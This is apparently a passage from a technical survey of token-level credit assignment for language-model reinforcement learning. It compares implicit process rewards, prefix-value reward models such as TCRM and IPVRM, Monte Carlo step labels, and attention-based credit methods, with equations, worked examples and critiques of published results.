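The fall to 51.5% is the most worrying result for process rewards, because a model that identified correct solutions almost perfectly in one collection was barely better than guessing on another in the same subject. Razin and colleagues scored only complete responses, but individual token rewards may be even more vulnerable. The rest of a response can outweigh a misleading word in the total score, but a token-level reward gives that word the wrong credit directly.

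### What the method's defenders can answer

In the same table, however, implicit models trained on chat were almost ten points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, neither kind did much better than chance on chat and code. The implicit models' weakness is therefore specific to changes in wording. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes generalise better across subjects.

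Razin and colleagues also prove that a model can learn to rank right answers above wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance was negligible before training, it can remain so. They therefore reject the suggestion, made by some researchers, that implicit rewards suffer because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked the valid cycle higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but never generated a valid cycle itself. These results do not explain why training would make a model worse at solving problems.

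Defenders can also point to the best-of-64 results. The DPO version learned only from the solutions of one 8-billion-parameter model, but it improved the choice among solutions from a Mistral model and a much larger Llama model. Those solutions were presumably worded differently from the ones it learned from. Developers can also limit the shift by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, as a later method called PRIME does. New outcome labels are easy to get because they require only checking the answer.

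Implicit reward models have had mixed results on agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to choose among five attempts at each task. Over nine kinds of task, the average score was 52.7 without a reward model, 54.7 with an implicit one and 61.5 with an explicit one. But the explicit model had learned from step values estimated by tree search, while the implicit model had only outcomes, so the difference in labels may account for much of the gap. The implicit model was also worse than no reward model on three of the nine, including simulated science experiments, where the score fell from 48.5 to 35.4. With a policy fine-tuned on the three kinds of task that the reward models had trained on, the implicit model improved scores on all three.

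Gao and colleagues defend the log-ratio but criticise how others train it. They argue that this training constrains only the total for a finished response, although users later read the partial sums. For their model, IPVRM, they train the log-ratio to predict the outcome from every prefix.

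## Predicting the outcome from every prefix

A loss that depends only on a response's total reward does not constrain the partial sums, so they can be wrong. A more direct approach is to train the reward model on unfinished text as well. After every token, the model predicts the outcome of the whole response, and the loss compares each prediction with the same outcome label. A token's credit is the change in the prediction when that token is added.

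### What the loss recovers

Let $v_t$ be the model's prediction after token $t$, $v_0$ its prediction from the prompt alone, and $R$ the outcome, which is 1 or 0. With squared error, the loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=0}^{T}(v_t - R)^2$$

Some continuations of a prefix $s$ succeed and others fail. If $V(s)$ is the prefix value under the policy that wrote the data, the average loss for predicting $v$ at that prefix is

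$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-R)^2 \mid s\big] = (v-V(s))^2 + V(s)\,(1-V(s))$$

The second term does not depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is the prefix value itself. Cross-entropy has the same minimiser.

This loss removes the ambiguity of fitting a sum. In the two-token example, where only AA is correct, the three ways of dividing credit all start from 0.25. After an opening A, their running totals are 0.50, 0.25 and −0.75, and their average squared errors are 0.25, 0.31 and 1.81. Only the first, which divides credit by the change in prefix value, reaches the minimum error.

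The credits add up to the final score minus the starting one, as they do with true prefix values. This holds for any sequence of predictions, however bad, so it is no evidence that the individual credits are right.

Cobbe and colleagues had already trained verifiers this way in 2021, and described them as a "token-level value function". They compared this design with a verifier that predicted only after the last token. The token-level version learned more slowly at first but ended up better, and it was still improving late in training when the other had begun to overfit. They thought this was because predicting at every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

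They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large solution-writing model, and took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. This would matter more for assigning credit than for ranking solutions, because a model can predict failure from the difficulty of the problem or a muddled style without finding any mistake.

### Differences from an ordinary reward model

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, take the same differences from a standard preference reward model that nobody trained on prefixes. They apply its existing scoring layer to the hidden state at every token and define the reward of token $t$ as

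$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Li and colleagues train no probe for RED and leave the reward model unchanged, although Zhang describes RED as a linear-regression probe trained on the reward model's hidden states.

The rewards add up to the response's score minus the score of the prompt alone, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Li and colleagues add that a redistribution can be useful without being optimal. This is a fair defence of RED as a training aid, but it doesn't show that the individual credits are accurate. In their illustration, the prompt asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the word "Yes" earns the largest reward in the answer. That would happen reliably only if the score after one word were a sensible forecast of the outcome, but the standard loss trains only the score after the last word.

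Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested such forecasts in seven reward models trained in the standard way. Halfway through two responses, the scores favoured the preferred one only 48% to 60% of the time. In the model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change in score from one token to the next was 9.18, or a typical jump of about 3 points. A difference of 1.5 points between two finished responses already implies an 82% probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred, so RED's token rewards from this model would be mostly noise. Li and colleagues used other reward models, which may behave better, but they acknowledge that their method cannot accurately reward each reasoning step.

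### Later predictions as training targets

Copying the outcome onto every prefix gives noisy targets early in a response, because the label also reflects everything that happens later. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, reduce this noise by using a property of correct prefix values. The value now must equal the average value one token later:

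$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\big]$$

In the two-token example, the starting value of 0.25 is the average of 0.5 after A and 0 after B. A model can therefore learn from its own later predictions as well as from the label. Their method, TC-λ, trains the prediction at each unfinished prefix towards

$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t}R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}v_{t+k}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the target is the outcome label, as in the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues. With $\lambda = 0$ it is the next prediction, and the label enters only at the last token. Suppose two tokens remain, the model's next two predictions are 0.6 and 0.9, and the answer is right. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775.

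Maystre and colleagues prove that learning from the next prediction can be far more data-efficient than learning directly from the labels. In their example, a process moves through several layers of $W$ states each, choosing the next state at random. With plenty of data, learning from the next prediction makes the expected squared error for a first-layer state $W$ times smaller. This is because trajectories that start in different states later pass through the same ones, so their data can be pooled.

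Text prefixes never merge in this way, because each contains its whole history. With a separate estimate for every prefix, both methods would return the share of continuations that succeeded, and the advantage would disappear. Any gain for language models must come from how a network generalises between similar prefixes. Maystre and colleagues say their theory no longer strictly applies there, but they report that TC-λ improved accuracy on four text-classification benchmarks and, on GSM8K, separated right solutions from wrong ones after only a few tokens.

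### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Preference data contain no final reward to predict, only a comparison. Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), Nikulkov's method, therefore uses the model's own score for the finished response as the target. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on the final scores and adds two terms for each response. With $r_t$ for the model's score after token $t$ and $r_T$ for its final score, they are

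$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{t<T}\big(r_t - \mathrm{SG}[r_T]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t<T}\big(r_t - \mathrm{SG}[r_{t+1}]\big)^2$$

The lookahead term trains each score towards the final one, and the smoothness term trains each score towards the next one. In the main experiments, the lookahead term has weight 0.01 and the smoothness term has weight 0.1. SG stands for stop-gradient, so training treats the target as a constant and adjusts only the earlier score.

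The lookahead and smoothness terms correspond to the two standard ways to learn a value function in reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo learning fits each prediction to the final reward, as the lookahead term does, while temporal-difference learning fits it to the next prediction, as the smoothness term does. Nikulkov proves that the expected final score given the prefix minimises the lookahead term. The smoothness term gives the same result if one fits the scores backwards from the last token, holding each score fixed while fitting the one before it.

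That second result requires the stop-gradient. Without it, the minimum for each score is halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. In the two-token example, with final scores fixed at 1 for AA and 0 otherwise, the smoothness term alone would then give 0.375 after A and 0.125 after B instead of 0.5 and 0, halving the difference between a good and a bad opening.

The stop-gradient in the lookahead term has a more practical purpose. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by moving its final scores towards its poor early predictions. Nikulkov reports that final accuracy degrades faster without the stop-gradient, but the published tables mostly show the opposite. At a lookahead weight of 0.1, they list a final accuracy of 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. The table captions may have been swapped.

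Using the model's own score as the target also limits what the method can learn. If the model overrates long answers, a perfectly trained TCRM will give credit to tokens that lead to long answers.

### Accuracy halfway through a response

Nikulkov trained four kinds of reward model on the same set of preferences. The table shows how often the response that was preferred in full also had the higher score at the halfway point. TC-λ is adapted here to preferences, with $\lambda = 0.95$, and the implicit rewards come from DPO.

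| Starting model | Standard | Implicit reward | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 75.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.0% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 77.8% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 79.8% | 71.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 79.7% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 78.3% | not reported | 88.9% |

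TCRM beats the standard model at every size, and its accuracy on complete responses stays within 0.6 points of the standard model's. Both terms contribute. On Llama 3.1 8B, half-response accuracy was 84.7% with both terms. At the same weights, it was 77.9% with only the lookahead term and 61.1% with only the smoothness term.

Implicit rewards predict the outcome surprisingly well from half a response, given that they are trained only on totals. At the halfway point, they lead on three of the seven models, and their accuracy is only about 4 to 5 points lower than on complete responses. A partial sum of token rewards already contains many of the terms in the total, whereas a standard model's halfway score has no such connection to its final score. On complete responses, however, implicit rewards are 6 to 11 points less accurate than the standard model.

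The methods that train on every prefix seem to need a large model, but part of the improvement with size may come from extra training updates. The 14B and 32B models were trained with batches of 16 instead of 32, so they received about twice as many updates per pass through the data. Both TC-λ and TCRM improve sharply at 14B, where the batch size changes.

Half-response accuracy also depends on the test data. A TCRM trained on the main preference set reached 84.6% on held-out pairs from that set, 71.1% on UltraFeedback and 58.0% on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Its accuracy on complete responses fell by similar amounts, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%, so the prefix scores transfer to other datasets about as well as the final ones.

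### Prefix values from log-ratios

The Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) of Gao and colleagues scores a prefix of $t$ tokens by its average log-ratio:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

They divide by $t$ because the sum tends to grow with length. The loss compares the score at every prefix with the outcome label, using a margin $m$:

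$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[R\log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is low for a prefix of a correct solution only if the prefix's score is well above $m$, and for a prefix of an incorrect solution only if its score is well below $-m$. The researchers set $m = 5$ and $\beta = 10$.

Without a margin, $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ would recover the prefix value if the network could output any score. The margin exaggerates that value. The table gives the sigmoid of the score that minimises the average loss at a prefix of known value.

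| Prefix value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Margin of 5 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

Gao and colleagues therefore call the result a margin-separated score rather than a calibrated probability. For their smallest Qwen model, a margin of 5 raised average best-of-N accuracy from 26.1% to 28.1% and also improved first-error localisation.

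The training data also change what the score means. The researchers sampled five solutions per problem, kept the problems with mixed results, and took one right and one wrong solution from each. So half the training solutions to each problem are right, even if the policy solves it only one time in five.

The cap on the implicit rewards of good responses also makes calibration harder. If half of the reference model's 100-token prefixes are promising, the trained model can at most double their total probability. Their average score therefore can't exceed 0.07, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of only 52%.

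The credits that IPVRM supplies are not differences between the scores it trains. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues use the change in the undivided sum, which for token $t$ is

$$t\,\bar v_t - (t-1)\,\bar v_{t-1} = \bar v_t + (t-1)(\bar v_t - \bar v_{t-1})$$

If the score stays at 2 throughout a solution, the predicted outcome never changes, but every token receives a credit of 2. The researchers criticise earlier implicit rewards for a mismatch between training and use, and this example shows that part of it remains in their own. They describe the credit as a local shaping signal, not a difference in probability.

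The best weighting of prefixes also depends on how the scores will be used. When Gao and colleagues gave later prefixes more weight in the loss, best-of-N accuracy improved, while giving earlier prefixes more weight improved first-error localisation. Ranking complete solutions depends mostly on the scores near the end, but locating the first error requires a low score as soon as the error occurs.

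### How close the learned values come to expectations

Nikulkov checked in three ways whether TCRM's intermediate scores equal the expected final score. In the first check, early scores were below the final score for preferred responses and above it for rejected ones. This would happen even with perfect predictions, because nobody can know from the opening which response will win. In the two-token example, the correct starting value of 0.25 is below the final score for AA and above it for every other response.

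In the second check, the prediction error shrank as more of the response became visible, as it should. But it did not reach zero, because the score often jumped at the marker that ends the response. Nikulkov explains that until then the response could still add something right or wrong. Assigning credit by differences in the score therefore gives the end marker a large share.

The third check is the most informative. If a score were the best possible prediction, its remaining error would be uncorrelated with the score itself. Instead, high scores tended to be followed by even higher final scores and low ones by even lower, which means that the model is too cautious with what it has read. Nikulkov concludes that the scores are only approximate expectations. (The checks ran separately on preferred and rejected responses, so even here a correlation of exactly zero isn't quite the right standard.)

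Some of TCRM's score trajectories look sensible. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow. Other trajectories show that the score tracks expected approval, not correctness. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the score for the answer "It is Rome" falls over the first two words, though they are correct, and recovers at "Rome".

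Gao and colleagues compared IPVRM's scores with whether the policy went on to answer correctly. They cut solutions to MATH problems at random points, appended each of the five most likely next tokens, and had the policy finish each of the 2,500 resulting prefixes once. The prefix value was higher for a prefix that led to a right answer than for one that led to a wrong answer 64% of the time, where 50% is chance. The one-token credits had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcomes.

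That correlation is weak evidence either way. If a typical token changes the chance of success by 2 percentage points, even perfect credits would correlate with single outcomes at only about 0.04. With 2,500 samples, the standard error is about 0.02, so the test could hardly distinguish perfect credits from useless ones. The 64% figure is better evidence, and it suggests that the prefix values contain real but limited information.

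### Monte Carlo step labels

Resampling continuations from a prefix estimates the same prefix values more directly. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularised this as a way to label steps without human annotators. The soft estimate is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard estimate is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

The every-prefix loss uses the same kind of evidence as resampling, but with only one continuation per prefix, the one already in the data. The network learns to average the outcomes, whereas resampling generates more continuations to average over. With eight continuations per step, resampling would generate about 18 million tokens for a 23,000-token solution divided into 200 steps.

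Even then the estimates are noisy. With eight continuations from a prefix of value 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 for one estimate and 0.25 for the difference between two. A step that changes the value by 0.1 would usually be indistinguishable from noise, and reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per prefix. *ProbePO* (2026), which trains a model by resampling from a few chosen points in each response, reports one response in which the credit for the middle of three segments was −0.41 with eight continuations and −0.10 with 32, although the signs of all three credits stayed the same.

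Hard estimates can also label a wrong step correct when the policy recovers from the error. If it recovers one time in ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds and the step is labeled correct. Sampling more continuations raises that chance.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard estimates with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven models to generate the continuations. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The 32-billion-parameter model did no better than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model (63.1% against 65.5%). The method's check for self-corrections raised agreement for every model, with a highest result of 71.0%. Better sampling cannot close the rest of the gap, because the labels estimate prefix values, while the human annotators judged whether each step was correct.

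### The same token under a different policy

This limit applies to every method in this section, and we can see it in the two-token example. So far, the policy has chosen A after A half the time. Suppose a different policy chooses A after A only 20% of the time, but its first token is still equally likely to be A or B.

| | Second A chosen 50% of the time | Second A chosen 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
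| Value at the start | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Value after an opening A | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Credit for the opening A | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Credit for a second A | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Credit for a B after A | −0.50 | −0.20 |

The opening A is the same token and leads to the same correct response, but its value has fallen from 0.5 under the first policy to 0.2 under the second, so it no longer passes a cut-off of 0.5. The mistake, a B after A, now lowers the value by less than half as much, because the second policy was likely to fail anyway. IPVRM's margin would widen the gap between the two opening scores, making them 0.5 for the first policy and 0.002 for the second.

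Nikulkov states that the expected score describes the outcome after continuation, not the quality of the prefix. If the training data contain equal numbers of responses from both policies, the model will learn a value of 0.35 after A, which is wrong for each policy.

Gao and colleagues address the dependence by retraining IPVRM on the current policy's responses. This keeps the values up to date, which a learner needs to compare possible next steps. But as the policy learns to write A after A, the value of the opening will rise towards 1, even though the opening was correct all along.

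## Credit from attention weights and gradients

RED gets token rewards by scoring every prefix of a response with a trained reward model, although that model never learned to score prefixes. Attention Based Credit (ABC), described in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), uses only the score of the complete response and divides it among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights.

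Attention is how a language model moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head compares the current hidden state with itself and the earlier ones, and a softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those hidden states. Each layer contains several heads with different weights.

The reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token, so ABC takes the attention weights from that position, in the last layer. It averages them over the heads, drops the weights on the prompt and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If $\bar a_t$ is the average weight on response token $t$, the token's credit is

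$$c_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\bar a_j}$$

Unlike attention pooling, ABC trains nothing and reads the weights from a model that already exists.

### A good and a bad token with the same credit

In this example, the response is the review "Funny but badly acted", each word is one token, and the last layer has two heads. The reward model gives the response a score of −0.5.

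| | Prompt | Funny | but | badly | acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Rescaled over the response | – | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Credit | – | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the final score. "Funny" and "badly" receive the same penalty, although one presumably raised the score and the other lowered it. If the score had been +0.5, both would have received +0.20. Similarly, if the pen solution gets a positive score for its right answer, the wrong subtraction also gets positive credit.

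Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but reply that a response with both good and bad parts will score near 0, so its credits will be small and have little effect on training. That defence requires zero to mean "neither good nor bad". This is true of the classifier in their film-review experiment, but a preference reward model's scores have no natural zero. If we added 1 to all of them, the review above would score +0.5 and all four penalties would become rewards.

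### The gap in the proof

Chan and colleagues also claim that ABC leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their proof treats the credits as potential-based shaping and defines the potential of a prefix as the final score times the attention weight accumulated so far. But a potential must be a function of the prefix, and neither the final score nor the final attention weights are known until the response is complete.

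In the two-token example, suppose AA scores 1 and AB scores 0, with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in both. The opening A earns 0.6 in AA and 0 in AB, so the potential after A would have to be both 0.6 and 0. The paper's notation assumes that the policy always picks its most likely next token, so each prefix has a single completion. But the potential must also account for tokens the policy would not pick. If the policy prefers AA, the potential after A is 0.6, which is still wrong for AB. For sampled text, the researchers suggest averaging over completions. This gives each prefix one potential but no longer reproduces the credits of individual responses.

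The conclusion is still correct, and it has a simpler proof. The researchers usually mix the credits with the original reward, giving weight $\beta$ to the credits and $1-\beta$ to a reward at the last token. The total for a response is then

$$\beta\, r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t + (1-\beta)\, r(x,y) = r(x,y)$$

Every response keeps its original total, so the best policy is the same by the strict return equivalence of Arjona-Medina and colleagues. This argument also covers $\beta = 1$, where Chan and colleagues say that their own proposition would not hold. (They also give a version that adds the credits to the full original reward. That doubles every total, which is harmless by itself but halves the relative weight of any KL penalty.)

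### An unchanged optimum that training can miss

The equal totals show which policy is best, but they don't guarantee that training will find it. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments, evaluates each token using the rewards from that token onwards. It leaves out earlier rewards because a later choice normally cannot affect them. In ABC, however, a later choice can change earlier rewards, because an early token's credit depends on the finished response.

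Suppose a policy has written A, and its next token will complete one of two responses with different attention weights.

| Response | Score | Weight on the first token | Weight on the second token | Credit of the second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| AB | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

AA has twice the score of AB, but 0.90 of it goes to the first A. The second token therefore receives 0.10 if it is A and 0.40 if it is B, so PPO learns to write AB. This error is a practical consequence of the gap in the proof. Potential-based shaping avoids it because the shaping reward already given depends only on the prefix, which is the same for both options.

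Keeping some of the reward at the end helps. With $\beta = 0.5$, the comparison becomes 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, which is the right order. The distortion may be small in practice. On film reviews, Chan and colleagues found that the average reward rose steadily as $\beta$ increased from 0 to 1.

Spreading the score evenly over the tokens has a similar flaw when responses differ in length. Suppose a policy has written nine tokens and can either stop at the tenth or continue to the twentieth, and both responses would score 1. From the tenth token onwards, the short response receives 1/10 = 0.10 and the long one 11/20 = 0.55. With positive scores, PPO would therefore favour longer responses even when they score no higher.

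### How much of the gain needs attention

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with the ordinary sparse reward, which arrives only at the last token, and with a uniform control that spreads the same score evenly. They used three tasks:

- In the film-review task, GPT-2, a small language model, wrote reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive ones.
- In the summarisation task, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J summarised Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries.
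- In the dialogue task, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered single requests, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences for helpful replies.

The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals. A method can score well by learning faster or by ending with a better policy.

| Task | Attention | Sparse | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
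| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On film reviews, ABC gained 1.11 over the sparse reward, while spreading the reward evenly lost 0.61. The whole gain therefore depends on where the credit goes. On summaries, ABC led both alternatives by 0.15, but the confidence intervals overlap, so there is no clear gain. On dialogue, ABC gained 0.77 over the sparse reward, but spreading the reward evenly gained 0.66. About 86% of ABC's improvement there came without any information from attention.

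Any dense reward seems to help training on longer responses. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, training with the sparse reward became unstable and often failed, but every dense method, including the uniform control, remained stable. The researchers note that they did not search extensively for better training settings, which might have prevented some of the failures.

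They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges pairs of responses. The model chose the ABC policy's answers over the sparse-reward policy's 69.32% of the time. They report no such comparison between ABC and the uniform policy, so it is unclear whether attention contributed to that result.

The film-review result is the best evidence that the weights carry useful information, and another control supports it. Replacing the reward model's attention with the policy's reduced average reward to roughly the level reached with the sparse reward, only slightly above the uniform control. If the benefit came from a general tendency of language models to attend to certain kinds of words, the policy's attention would probably have helped more.

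### Later tests by other groups

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, repeated the comparison of sparse and uniform rewards, using Chan and colleagues' code for film reviews and dialogue. They measured the finished policy's reward on test prompts, averaged over five runs, and both differences changed direction. Uniform reward now scored higher than sparse reward on film reviews (7.73 to 6.86) and lower on dialogue (6.17 to 6.93). The change of measure may explain some of this, because uniform reward could speed up early learning without leading to a better final policy. Still, the 86% figure comes from one set of runs on one measure, and the true share could be quite different. For summaries, Cao and colleagues switched to another implementation after having difficulty reproducing the results.

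Their own method, SCAR, splits a response into tokens, phrases or sentences and estimates how much each part changes the reward model's score. It adds each part to many selections of the other parts, leaving blanks for the missing ones, and averages the resulting changes in score. This average, called the Shapley value, can be negative, and the values for all the parts add up to the response's score. SCAR is slower than ABC and requires a reward model that can sensibly score text with gaps. The researchers warn that this requirement may rule out rewards that only check a final answer.

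A language model judged 1,000 pairs of summaries, and SCAR's won 60.3% of the time against ABC's and 61.2% against the sparse-reward policy's. On dialogue, SCAR's win rates were 54.9% and 56.3%. Comparing ABC with sparse reward through their results against SCAR is indirect, but the results suggest that the two methods produced policies of similar quality. That is hard to reconcile with ABC's 69% win rate over sparse reward in the original dialogue experiment.

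*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to ABC. On a set of requests for help, attention credit raised the average test reward from 5.94 to 6.24 and the win rate against the untrained policy from 48.7% to 51.4%. On UltraFeedback, the reward rose from 4.35 to 4.42 and the win rate from 57.6% to 61.4%. But the experiments had no uniform control, so these gains may come from denser reward alone.

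Koo and colleagues also tried two methods, SHAP and LIME, that estimate each token's effect by masking parts of the text. Both had higher win rates than attention on the first data set and lower ones on UltraFeedback. These methods can distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones, but the researchers put the estimates through a softmax before multiplying them by the reward. The softmax makes all the weights positive, so every token again gets credit of the same sign.

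### Do attention weights show what a score depends on?

ABC treats a token's attention weight as a measure of how much the token matters to the score. But the weight only sets how much of the token's vector enters the average, and the effect on the score also depends on the vector itself. In the review above, suppose the vectors for "Funny" and "badly" would change the score by +2.25 and −3.50 at full weight, and the other two words have no effect. Although both words have a weight of 0.40, they contribute +0.90 and −1.40, which add up to the score of −0.50.

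Earlier layers mix information from the preceding text into each token's hidden state, so a high weight on a full stop at the last layer may reflect the whole sentence before it. This could explain an example from Cao and colleagues, in which ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. They report that ABC's credit tends to concentrate near the end of a response.

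Researchers were already debating whether attention explains a model's predictions before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. They also found that very different attention weights for the same text could leave the prediction almost unchanged.

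Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights had been chosen separately for each text, with no model that would produce them. They trained models to produce such weights consistently, then gave the weights, held fixed, to a simpler network. The network did worse with the alternative weights than with the original ones, which suggests that the original weights had captured information about the task. But on some data sets, they found that uniform attention worked about as well as learned attention, and in such cases the weights can explain little.

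Neither study tested large reward models, and later work on large language models raises another concern. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that these models put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. They attribute this to the requirement that attention weights sum to 1, which forces a head to assign weight even when nothing in the context is relevant.

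ABC avoids the most obvious consequence because it drops the prompt's weights, and the first tokens are normally in the prompt. But it then rescales the remaining weights, which obscures how small they may have been. If 95% of the weight is on the prompt, the other 5% determines how the entire score is divided, and rescaling makes small, possibly arbitrary differences between tokens twenty times larger.

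Attention weights are at best a rough guide to a token's influence, and they don't show whether that influence is positive or negative. They could still speed up training. Since the credit falls mostly on late tokens, one useful control would be a fixed rule that gives later tokens more credit without using attention. Another would be to shuffle the attention weights within each response. The original experiments include neither control.

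### Credit from the policy's own attention

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit using the policy's own attention, without a reward model. It starts from GRPO, which compares the outcomes of several solutions to the same problem and gives every token in a solution the same update strength. The method multiplies that strength by 1.5 for tokens that appear to organise the reasoning.

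They find these tokens by running the finished solution through a copy of the policy and recording its attention in five of the middle layers. The extra run is necessary because the fast attention code in modern training systems does not store the weights. They sort the heads by how far back they look on average, and call the nearest-looking 30% local and the farthest-looking 30% global. Two measures follow, with $\bar A_{t,s}$ for the average attention weight from position $t$ to an earlier position $s$:

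$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s\le t}\bar A^{\text{local}}_{t,s}\min(t-s,\,10), \qquad \mathrm{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}(s)}\bar A^{\text{global}}_{t,s}$$

WAAD measures how far back the local heads attend from a token on average, with distances capped at 10. If half the attention weight is on the previous token and half is on a token 40 back, WAAD is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. WAAD tends to rise where a new phrase begins. FAI measures how much attention the token at position $s$ receives from the global heads at the positions in $\mathcal{T}(s)$, which are 10 to 100 tokens later. Li and colleagues call a token with high FAI an anchor.

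One version of the method strengthens updates at the tokens that open phrases, which it identifies by sharp changes in WAAD. Another strengthens updates at anchors, the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. A combined version also strengthens updates at anchors, but when an anchor is easy to predict from the words just before it, part of its bonus moves back to the token that opened the phrase.

To test whether anchors matter, the researchers replaced single tokens in solutions to 70 problems with other likely tokens and let the model continue. The new continuation shared fewer content words with the original when the replaced token had high FAI (an overlap of 0.534) than when it had low FAI (0.631), and this was true in 87% of trials. Anchors therefore seem to influence the text that follows, but this doesn't show that they contribute to a correct answer.

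The training experiments have better controls than ABC's. One control strengthens randomly chosen tokens, and another strengthens tokens where the model was most uncertain about what to write. The table gives per cent accuracy on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, on a mixed question-answering set, and averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens with stronger updates | Countdown | Questions | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model |
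|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 47.8 | 37.1 | 39.6 |
| Most uncertain | 57.7 | 48.0 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Phrase openings | 59.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| Anchors | 60.4 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Combined | 63.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

On Countdown, the combined rule gained 10.5 points over GRPO. Choosing random tokens instead gained 2.4 points, and choosing uncertain tokens gained 5.1, so neither control accounts for more than about half of the gain. On mathematics, the controls gained almost nothing. When the researchers applied the combined rule to the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens instead, the 8B model's average fell from 39.4 to 32.5.

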